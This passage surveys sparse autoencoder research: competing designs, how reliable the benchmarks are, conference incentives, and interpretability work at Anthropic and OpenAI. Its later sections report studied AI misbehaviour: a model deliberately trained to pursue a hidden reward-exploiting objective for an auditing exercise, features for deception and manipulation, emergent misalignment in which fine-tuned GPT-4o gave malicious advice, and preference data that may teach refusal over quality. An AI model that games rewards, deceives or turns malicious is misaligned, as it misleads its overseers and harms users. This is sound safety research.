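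Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The new latents were clearly better than those of BatchTopK and Matryoshka at identifying the subject of an exam question, with little or no loss on grammar and about the same reconstruction. On Gemma, a measure of how sharply latents change between tokens was 0.10 for the lasting group and 0.15 for the equivalent group in a Matryoshka autoencoder. But across all latents it was 0.13, the same as for BatchTopK. The design therefore seems to separate steady latents from changeable ones without making the autoencoder steadier overall.

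In a steering test of 30 features, the temporal design also produced more coherent text than other autoencoders for the same effect. This result doesn't show whether it could beat prompting, which had easily outperformed autoencoders in the Stanford benchmark.

In the same month, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), a team from the start-up Goodfire, Harvard and several other institutions, made a similar criticism in *Priors in Time* but proposed a different remedy. They found that the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variation in an activation. Their design splits each activation into a part predictable from context and a new part, and applies the sparsity rule only to the new part. Both papers have authors at Harvard's Kempner Institute, so researchers there may have been discussing the idea.

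### Cheaper data and slower encoders

In the earlier example of a French legal text, a one-step encoder gave 0 for French and 1.4 for law, when the correct values were 1 and 2. Repeated estimates can fix this. Subtracting 1.4 times the law direction from the activation leaves a remainder that scores 0.64 for French. Subtracting 0.64 times the French direction from the original activation then raises the law score to 1.78, and further rounds bring both scores closer to the correct values.

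Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, used a more elaborate version of this idea in BeFOND, which has no encoder. They also adjusted training so that rare features would not be learned more slowly than common ones. On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND with about 524,000 latents matched Gemma Scope at detecting concepts after roughly 6 million training tokens, whereas the Gemma Scope autoencoders had used 8 billion. The researchers work at the Astera Institute, UC Berkeley, University College London, Goodfire and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

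That comparison exaggerates the practical saving. BeFOND uses more computation per token, and ordinary autoencoders also learn early in training most of what these tests measure. Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores were close to their final level after 50 million tokens. BeFOND's steady improvement with width may matter more, because the competing designs largely stopped improving as they got wider.

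Training on more specialised text is simpler than changing the design. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones. The three researchers worked at Parsed, a small London company, but a university could have afforded the project. By the same calculation as for Gemma Scope, even the autoencoder with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B needed only about six A100-hours, although it would not fit on one GPU. Very wide autoencoders need a lot of computing mainly when they have to cover every subject.

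### What common tests found

Authors usually choose the measures for judging their own designs. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training seven designs on the same 500 million tokens of text in the same order, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The benchmark's eight tests cover reconstruction, interpretability, how well latents detect concepts, and whether editing a latent changes only what it should. One test starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse people's professions with their gender. If the autoencoder has separated the two concepts, removing the latents for gender should make the classifier better at recognising professions.

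Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven. But at typical levels of sparsity, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests. Making autoencoders wider generally improved reconstruction and interpretability scores, but it made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

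Karvonen and colleagues note that most papers on new designs mainly measured reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. This measure can mislead, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, without explaining anything.

The results also depended on the language model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka lost its advantage on the test of gender and profession. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents these concepts only weakly. A group that could run only Pythia might reasonably have concluded that nesting improved little.

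SAEBench was a MATS project, done mostly by independent researchers and staff of the nonprofit Decode Research. Karvonen and Nanda worked on both the benchmark and the Matryoshka autoencoder, so others have reason to check the results. Testing one autoencoder takes only an hour or two on a gaming graphics card.

### Are the gains larger than the noise?

In May 2026, David Chanin of Decode Research, MATS and University College London tested the tests. He had worked on SAEBench and on the discovery of absorption. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, he first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores must differ by about

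$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is statistically reliable. The 2.78 allows for having only five runs.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
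| Separating gender from profession, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one category without harming others, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last test, a typical score would have to almost double before anyone could be confident of an improvement. The first row also shows that the gap of 0.03 between full training and a frozen decoder, one of the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, is too small to trust from one test of each.

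This experiment measured only the noise in the tests. Chanin also trained four versions of Matryoshka with different numbers of nested levels, using three seeds for each and 300 million tokens per run. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine measures, each seed produced a different winner. A researcher who trained each version once would have picked a "best" design mostly by luck.

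Larger differences were easier to detect. When Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka at two levels of sparsity, the measures gave broadly similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.44. The average correlation was only 0.08 among the four similar versions of Matryoshka.

Chanin also used artificial data with 16,384 known features so that he could check test scores against the right answers. Scores on concept detection tests tracked an autoencoder's true quality fairly well, but scores on the gender and profession test did not. In the artificial version of that test, a perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real models, scores on that test and on the test of damaging one category sometimes fell as training progressed. Chanin advised researchers to stop using both tests.

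Those were two of the five SAEBench tests on which Matryoshka had scored best, so its overall lead is now less certain. Its main achievement, cutting the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05, is more certain. Chanin did not check the absorption test, but the drop is far larger than any noise he measured in other tests, and there is a clear explanation for it. The evidence for BeFOND also looks fairly strong, because Chanin and his co-authors used the two kinds of test that had proved most reliable. Claims that a small refinement improves an existing design are much harder to believe without repeated runs.

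### Finding concepts nobody had named

Most of these tests start with a concept the researcher has already chosen. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the negative results. A researcher can train a probe or write a prompt for a known concept, but has nothing to put in the prompt when trying to find out which concepts matter. They accept that autoencoders may be worse at acting on known concepts, but consider them especially good at discovering unknown ones. They suggest using autoencoders to look for hidden biases in AI systems, or for patterns in text that predict people's health.

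*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a method by Movva and colleagues for generating hypotheses from text. Suppose a researcher has thousands of news headlines and the number of clicks each received. An autoencoder first converts each headline's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text, into a few active latents. A statistical method such as LASSO, which also uses an L1 penalty, here to limit the number of predictors, then picks the latents that best predict clicks. Finally, a language model compares headlines that activate each chosen latent with headlines that don't, and describes the difference as a hypothesis. The 2026 paper adds a way to account for other factors, such as the article's topic.

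Many of the usual objections to autoencoders matter less here, because the researcher is studying the headlines and not the language model. If a hypothesis holds for new headlines, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the latent behind it, or whether another training run would find that latent. Absorption can still hide a pattern, and with thousands of latents, some will predict clicks by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which brings the approach to economics, therefore generates many hypotheses and formally tests them.

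*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used autoencoders to find differences between chatbots' answers. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or detail than GPT-5 does, and Grok-4 scored 45.6 higher on the study's measure of this. Grok-4 also scored 46.3 higher than GPT-5 for offering further help, and 20.4 higher than a Qwen3 model for adding disclaimers. Other hypotheses, about punctuation, code formatting and corrupted characters, are less interesting as concepts, though a developer would probably want to know about the corrupted characters.

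Bhalla and colleagues used their temporal autoencoder to examine an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. They compared the average latent values for chosen and rejected answers. Rejected answers activated latents for crime and violence, as expected, but also latents for legal language, quotations and transition words. When the team read the examples, they found that people often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one. People consistently chose the useless answer, even though it was often a single irrelevant sentence and the harmful answer was longer and more polished. A chatbot trained on these choices might learn to prioritize refusal over quality.

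A word count would have shown the difference in length, but only to someone who thought to check. The Matryoshka autoencoder was less helpful on the same data, producing latents for things like bicycle parts. These results come from only one dataset, and a language model wrote the latents' descriptions. The obvious baseline is to have a language model read samples of both kinds of answer and list the differences. To be useful for discovery, autoencoders would need to be cheaper or more reliable than that, or find things it misses.

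### Progress or a search for novelty?

The run of new designs seems to reflect both technical progress and publication incentives. Matryoshka greatly reduced a known failure, and a company with the resources to use any alternative adopted it. Companies also developed their own variants, even though they depend less on conference papers, so publication rewards can't be the whole explanation.

For smaller changes, it is often impossible to tell an improvement from a lucky seed. A team that tries several variants will usually find one that scores best on something, and its paper will look much like one about a real advance. Limited computing is a weak excuse for not training with several seeds. By the earlier estimates, training BatchTopK and Matryoshka three times each at 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million tokens per run, would take less than two days on four A100s, even with inefficient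 code.

Dependence on released autoencoders probably had more effect on what these papers tested. Bhalla and colleagues say they chose their models, layers and settings to allow comparison with autoencoders on Neuronpedia, which led them to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka, SAEBench, BeFOND and Chanin's study all used the same layer for their main results on a real language model, so it is still unclear how well the rankings apply to other layers or models.

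## What conferences reward: models, review records and rule changes

A group with a fixed computing budget can train three autoencoder designs once each, or one design three times. Trying three designs gives the group more chances at a publishable result. If careers depend on publications, training each design only once could become common in a field without anyone intending to lower standards.

### How weaker methods spread without cheating

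Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated this process with 100 imaginary laboratories. The labs test hypotheses, and one new hypothesis in ten is true. Each lab has a power, $W$, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true. It also has a level of effort, $e$, from 1 to 100, which covers everything a careful lab does to avoid false positives. Effort takes time, so the chance that a lab starts an investigation in a given time step is

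$$h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e.$$

When a hypothesis is false, the lab's chance of getting a positive result anyway is

$$f = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e}.$$

Higher statistical power brings more false positives unless labs also put in more effort. For example, a lab that declared every hypothesis true would have perfect power, but every false hypothesis it tested would become a false positive.

Journals in the simulation publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The formulas give these rates for a lab at that level and for two less careful ones, if nobody does replications:

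| Effort | Investigations per 1,000 time steps | False positive rate | Papers per 1,000 time steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 5% | 78 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 20% | 199 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 67% | 680 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It works faster, but most of its advantage comes from false positives, which journals can't tell from real findings.

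After each time step, the simulation picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most credit for publications, as if that lab's students had started a lab of their own. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort vary, average effort fell sharply and false findings became much more common. This happens because labs that happen to be less careful publish more and new labs copy them, although no lab in the simulation cheats or decides to be less careful.

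Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even under conditions that favored replication. Journals published every replication, for half the credit of a new result, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned. Effort still fell to near the minimum when half of all studies were replications. Careful labs could do better on average, but other labs copied the highest scorers, which were careless labs that had escaped detection.

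Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over the period despite repeated advice to use larger samples. The lack of improvement fits the simulation, though it doesn't show why researchers ignored the advice.

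A typical hypothesis in autoencoder research is that a new sparsity rule improves on the old one. Testing this carefully would include repeated runs and well-tuned baselines. A lab that ran Chanin's comparison of similar Matryoshka versions without the repeated runs could have reported any of several "improvements", depending on the random seed.

The simulation fits this field only partly. Its journals never publish a negative result on a new hypothesis, but machine-learning conferences have accepted several papers about the failures of autoencoders. The simulation also counts all papers equally. Smaldino and McElreath expected that adding prestigious journals would favour surprising results, which are more likely to be wrong. That bias could affect critics of autoencoders as much as their inventors. A finding that autoencoders lose to a simple baseline is also publishable, and a careless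 team could reach it by choosing poor latents.

Labs in the simulation gain nothing directly from good work, whereas real researchers also depend on their colleagues' respect. Smaldino and McElreath accept that this need for respect may be enough to maintain standards in some fields. The simulation therefore shows that publication rewards could produce many weak improvements, but not how much they have done so in sparse autoencoder research.

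### When reviewers adapt too

Reviewers' behaviour is fixed in that simulation, but real reviewers respond to their workload. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, modelled the choices of both authors and reviewers. Authors choose between safe research, planned around what reviewers are likely to accept, and exploratory research, which may go unrecognised. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality.

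In a made-up example, an accepted paper is worth 10 points to its author, a safe project costs 2 and an exploratory one costs 3. Careful reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 20% of safe ones, and superficial reviewers do the reverse. If a share $y$ of reviews is superficial, the safe project's advantage is

$$1 + 10 \times (0.4y - 0.2) = 4y - 1.$$

The 1 is the cost saved, and the rest is the difference in expected reward from acceptance. Safe projects have a higher net reward when more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, even though careful reviewers strongly prefer exploratory work.

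If safe papers also add to reviewers' workload, more reviewers take shortcuts, which rewards safe papers even more. When both effects are strong enough, the model has two stable outcomes. Either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors play safe and reviewers skim. The second outcome can persist even if most people dislike it, because an author or reviewer who changes alone is worse off.

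Liu and colleagues' model mainly concerns papers and reviews produced by AI, and its numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from a real conference. Reviewing workloads are heavy in practice, and ICLR 2026 needed 76,139 reviews, or nearly four per submission. But the model provides little evidence about whether reviewers favour novelty, because a safe project can also be new. A reviewer can recognise in minutes that a sparsity rule slightly better than BatchTopK is new, while a new question about what autoencoders are for is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators, who gave highly novel proposals lower scores. If conference reviewers behave similarly, they would encourage variants of familiar designs more than departures from them.

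### What researchers say about the rewards

Interpretability researchers have made similar complaints about their own field. Orgad and colleagues argue that conferences can accept a paper purely because its method is new, without evidence that it is useful, and that reviewers may dismiss practical applications as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method must at least improve on an established benchmark, but interpretability has few agreed tests of success. SAEBench has partly filled that gap for autoencoders since 2025, although some of its tests later proved unreliable.

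Eleven of the paper's 12 authors list a university, so they would know these pressures first-hand. The position paper aims to persuade colleagues to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. Its claim about acceptance rests on the authors' experience, not on a comparison of accepted and rejected papers. Two of the authors, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, also wrote *Mechanistic?*, so the two papers' criticisms of the field aren't fully independent.

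Their only figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This isn't an estimate of how much interpretability research is impractical, because the workshop's subject prompted reviewers to look for this fault and one objection was enough to count a paper. Authors also chose to submit to a workshop on practical uses, so interpretability papers in general might do worse. And the figure covers submissions, so it doesn't measure what conferences reward, which is the subject of the argument.

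*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of negative result. In one, researchers invent a method and find that it does no better than existing ones. In the other, they show that an established method performs worse than people expected. Karl and colleagues think the second kind has a better reputation and gets published more often.

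Published research on sparse autoencoders may leave out most cases where a team's own design turned out no better than TopK. Readers would still see new designs that beat the old ones, and papers showing that someone else's autoencoders fail. But other students may then spend weeks of scarce GPU time on an idea that has already failed, and published designs would look more impressive than if the failures were published too.

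Karl and colleagues also argue that rewarding performance shuts out researchers with little computing. This applies less to autoencoders than to large language models, because researchers can compare narrow autoencoders on small models with little computing. They also say researchers rarely re-implement and benchmark existing methods because a new method is much more likely to be published, which fits the autoencoder literature better. Theirs is a position paper, and its four authors acknowledge that conferences have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results.

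### Which critical papers conferences accepted

Papers reporting failures could be published. ICML 2025 accepted both AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the MIT-led study of probing. Both papers also contributed more than the negative result. Wu and colleagues supplied a steering benchmark and a new method, ReFT-r1, and released sets of directions as large as a typical autoencoder's for both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means. The probing study compared methods in four difficult situations: scarce data, rare concepts, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

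Other critical papers proposed remedies. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, also at ICML 2025, analyses weaknesses in sparse autoencoders and a related type of network, then proposes a hybrid of the two. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, which ICLR accepted for 2026, offers a theory of why sparse autoencoders often fail to recover the true features and proposes a version that weights parts of the reconstruction error differently.

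ICML accepted *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) for 2026, and the paper's argument didn't depend on a remedy for the problem it describes. Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on reasoning text with activations on other text. The paper uses a simplified mathematical analysis to show how a sparsity penalty can favour simple, stable signals that accompany a behaviour over the more varied activity within it. A latent that seems to represent reasoning may therefore respond to cues that tend to appear in reasoning text. Because the analysis gives a reason to expect this failure, the conclusion is relevant to more than one set of autoencoders.

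These papers suggest that a negative result was easier to publish with a benchmark, a broad comparison, a theory or a fix. But all of them were accepted, so without similar papers that ICML and ICLR rejected, they can't show whether the additions mattered to reviewers. Good researchers might make such additions anyway after finding a problem.

The additions also take up critics' time. Wu and colleagues could have studied another language model or more layers in the time they spent building ReFT-r1. But a benchmark lets later researchers test their own ideas, as Jørgensen and Hansen did. The demand for an extra contribution isn't necessarily bad for science, even if it delays some negative results and keeps modest ones out of the main conferences.

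### Why public reviews are a poor sample

Many machine-learning conferences use OpenReview, a website that can make reviews public. Anyone could use the public reviews to compare what reviewers wrote about new autoencoder designs with what they wrote about reported failures, and to check whether they asked the critics for a new method. The comparison would be incomplete, however, because most of the rejected papers are missing from the public record.

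NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%. The *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, covers 5,275 accepted papers and only 251 rejected ones. The public record therefore includes nearly every accepted paper but only about 1.5% of the other submissions, and an acceptance rate calculated from it would be 95%.

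The few visible rejections aren't a random sample. According to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, public scores come from submissions that opted in to their release. Authors who think reviewers treated them unfairly may be more willing to show the reviews, while a student who plans to resubmit may prefer to hide them. A few angry exchanges about novelty would therefore be weak evidence about the typical review.

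In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) analysed 191 position papers with public reviews. They found that 76% of the ICML papers they could see had been accepted, but they warn against treating such figures as real acceptance rates. They used a language model to sort the papers by main claim. About 75% proposed improving an existing practice, such as a flawed benchmark, and 17% called for a new direction. One person who labelled the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with 81% of its labels.

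Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical average scores, 6.24 for the critiques and 6.29 for the new directions on a ten-point scale. Critiques were common, but reviewers showed no sign of preferring them. Yang and colleagues suggest that authors favour critiques because they are easier to support with measurements and less risky for a career. The same could be true of autoencoder research, where rewards might influence which projects students start even if reviewers judge the finished papers evenly. However, arguing for an opinion in a position paper is different from running experiments. The missing rejections could also hide a preference.

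ICLR is a better place to look because it also publishes reviews of rejected papers. But with so few autoencoder papers, even complete records could reveal a strong preference for new methods but probably not a moderate one. Suppose ICLR accepted 27% of papers that reported failures and 37% of papers that proposed methods. A researcher would need about 340 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. The total would be nearly five times the 138 papers in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. If the acceptance rate for methods were 54%, twice the rate for failures, about 50 of each would be enough.

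Review records would also leave out papers that nobody submitted. A student who expects reviewers to dismiss a replication may never write it up.

### Contribution types at NeurIPS 2026

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS introduced a rule requiring authors in the main track to choose one of five contribution types: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. All five use the same review form, but reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each. Nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

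The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines set a demanding standard for negative results. A failed experiment isn't enough by itself, so authors need to support the result with deeper analysis, a proof or both. The result also has to contradict a common belief and change how researchers approach an important question. However, authors don't have to offer a solution, which should remove some of the pressure to attach a new method to every criticism.

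NeurIPS (2026) gave two older papers as examples of this category. One proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. The other used experiments and theory to show that the usual explanations for why neural networks work on new data were inadequate. Both are among the best-known papers in machine learning, so a doctoral student with a modest negative result might reasonably conclude that their work doesn't belong in the category.

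"A is for Absorption" would fit the new negative results category well because it combined an unexpected failure with a proof of its cause. A careful repeat of AxBench on a different language model would be harder to fit, because simple methods have already beaten autoencoders in several papers and another such result would no longer contradict what most researchers believe. The category rewards the first team to overturn a belief much more than a second team that checks the first team's result.

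The second team could still submit under the general type, where the guidelines value new insight from evaluating an existing method as much as a new method. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) also encourages detailed analysis of existing methods and their limitations. So the official rules don't require new designs. If reviewers favour them anyway, the reason is probably the one Karl and colleagues give, that significance is hard to judge and a better score is easy to see.

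The concept and feasibility type may help groups with little computing power because it lets authors propose an idea too large to test fully in one paper, if the evidence they do have is strong. A university team could, for example, propose a design for very wide autoencoders and test it only on a small model. But the standard for originality is high here too, so the type does not help someone whose main contribution is a careful check of another group's work.

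NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published submission or acceptance figures by type, so it is too early to tell whether the change increased the number of negative results. It can't explain earlier ones such as AxBench, which appeared more than a year before the submission deadline of 6 May 2026. Authors learned the decisions on 24 September, and any effect on the choice of projects will probably show up first in papers for 2027.

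### A track for replications

NeurIPS 2026 also gave replications an official place for the first time. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as a community experiment in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results. Some universities used it in teaching, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around it. The challenge's organisers acknowledge in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the field's usual emphasis on novelty does little to reward replications. They say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is worth as much as a confirmation.

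NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires authors submitting a replication to the new track to first get it accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They can then present it at the conference in Sydney, but it doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings as an ordinary NeurIPS paper would. A student would gain a journal paper and an audience, which is a real improvement on an unpublished replication, but a hiring committee that counts NeurIPS papers might still give no credit for it.

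NeurIPS has accepted only 16 papers for its replication track so far, about one for every 330 papers in the previous year's main track. A separate track for journal articles has 64 papers from TMLR, according to the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026). The number of replications may be small because few researchers attempted them, few met the conditions, or many authors didn't hear about the track in time. The count is a weak measure of how much replication takes place, since replications also appear inside papers on other subjects.

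The rules also exclude some of the most influential autoencoder research. A submission in the usual form has to concern work published at a leading machine-learning conference or journal since 2025. *Towards Monosemanticity* meets neither condition, because Anthropic published it on its own website in 2023. Newer research that appears only on a company's website wouldn't qualify either. A student can still replicate such work and submit the result to TMLR or a conference, but a replication of that work alone wouldn't qualify for the track.

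## What the frontier companies chose to study, and the reasons they gave

Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can publish on a company website and still reach most of the field, so conference decisions should matter less to them. Their papers and posts usually give reasons for their choices. Those reasons are useful evidence but also serve as publicity, and outsiders seldom hear about the projects a company turned down.

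### Anthropic: from one layer to Claude

Before using sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to build language models without superposition by training them so that very few neurons were active at once. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, and each one determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token) is

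$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues decided they couldn't build fully readable models this way, so they turned to autoencoders, which they could apply to a trained model.

Their 2023 project on a one-layer model needed so little computing that a university could have done it. By the same arithmetic as for Gemma Scope, training even the widest autoencoder, with 131,072 latents, would take less than a day on one A100.

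The next step was out of reach for a university. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major worry after the 2023 paper was that the method might not work on large models, and so might never help with AI safety. Eight months after that paper, they had trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation.

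Many of the extra latents never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The inactive share was about 2% in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many that activated (roughly 12 million).

One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery, security flaws in code and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such latents, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. Still, these latents are a good reason to study a capable model, since a one-layer model may have no concept of deception.

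Outsiders can't check Templeton and colleagues' results. They did not report the model's size and left the units off some graphs, citing both safety and competition. They posted the same paper to a preprint server in May 2026, so anyone counting company papers by date could easily mistake it for new work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wanted a kind of brain scan that could find dangerous tendencies in a model before its abilities became overwhelming, and aimed to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He also wrote that Anthropic would use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that have to explain their decisions. He told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too.

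### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its tools could help with such a scan. One group deliberately gave a model a fault, and other teams tried to find it without knowing what it was. The model had learned to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need it.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and Amodei reports that some teams made good use of interpretability tools. The successful teams had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. This suggests that such access helps a great deal, though with four teams it is hard to separate its effect from skill or luck.

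The exercise is weaker evidence for autoencoders in particular. Google DeepMind's interpretability team admired it but pointed out that the training data contained some obviously suspicious documents, so a team could make a lot of progress with a good text search. A company checking a model that had accidentally learned a bad objective might have no such documents to find.

### Autoencoders in safety assessments

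Anthropic was still using autoencoders in 2026. Its *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how assessors experimented with autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

Later that year, Anthropic used similar methods for its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. According to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained an autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a version of the model from partway through the later stages of training. The assessors then estimated which latents most affected a given output. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The card for the next model, Claude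 Opus 4.7, included the same kind of analysis as a routine part of the assessment.

An assessor with thousands of transcripts could use such latents to decide which transcripts to read closely. But a latent labelled "guilt and shame" might respond to any text about guilt, including someone else's guilt. University tests had already shown that latents with accurate descriptions can stay inactive on texts that fit those descriptions. For an assessor, missing a case of deception could matter more than a false alarm.

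The cards also describe cases that Anthropic's staff selected. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic reported how often the latents flagged a problem, how often the flag was correct, and how often a simple probe would have done as well.

### OpenAI: 16 million latents on GPT-4

OpenAI also tested whether autoencoders would work on its largest model. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they had trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They had changed the training so that only 7% of the latents were inactive, a far smaller share than in Anthropic's largest autoencoder.

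OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-4's activations. If it were 12,288 numbers, as in GPT-3, just comparing every activation with every latent would take about a year on four A100s. This estimate excludes the rest of the autoencoder's training and the computing needed to run GPT-4.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing. The same result looks excellent on a more common measure, which compares the damage with the damage from setting every activation to zero. By that measure, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. However, even a poor reconstruction scores high, because setting the activations to zero ruins a language model's predictions.

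Improving on this would have been very expensive. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. The autoencoder's computing is proportional to latents times tokens, so it grows as

$$n \times n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}.$$

Doubling the number of latents takes about three times the computing. Going from 16 million to a billion would take roughly 900 times as much if the trend held, though it would have to break eventually. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or even trillions of features, a scale at which limited computing becomes a problem for companies too.

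Much of the research didn't depend on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues ran many of the same tests on GPT-2 small, which any student can use, and usually got similar results. They released their code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the GPT-4 latents. They didn't release GPT-4's parameters, so outsiders could read example texts for a latent but couldn't steer GPT-4 with it.

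### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it hoped to use autoencoder features to monitor and steer its models. A year later, researchers outside the company had given it a good test case. They had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Outsiders could produce the effect because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, but they couldn't look at GPT-4o's activations to find the cause.

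Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. For example, after training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o, then recorded each latent's average value on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents that had risen the most. Ten stood out because adding them made the original model malicious and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The most effective seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Its average value separated the misaligned models in the study from the others, and it sometimes rose before the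 ordinary tests showed a problem.

Defenders of autoencoders recommend this kind of use. The team knew which behaviour it wanted to explain but had no reason to look for a persona, so it could not have trained a probe for one at the start. But reading a model's written reasoning gave a similar clue in separate experiments on OpenAI's o3-mini, where models rewarded for bad answers sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

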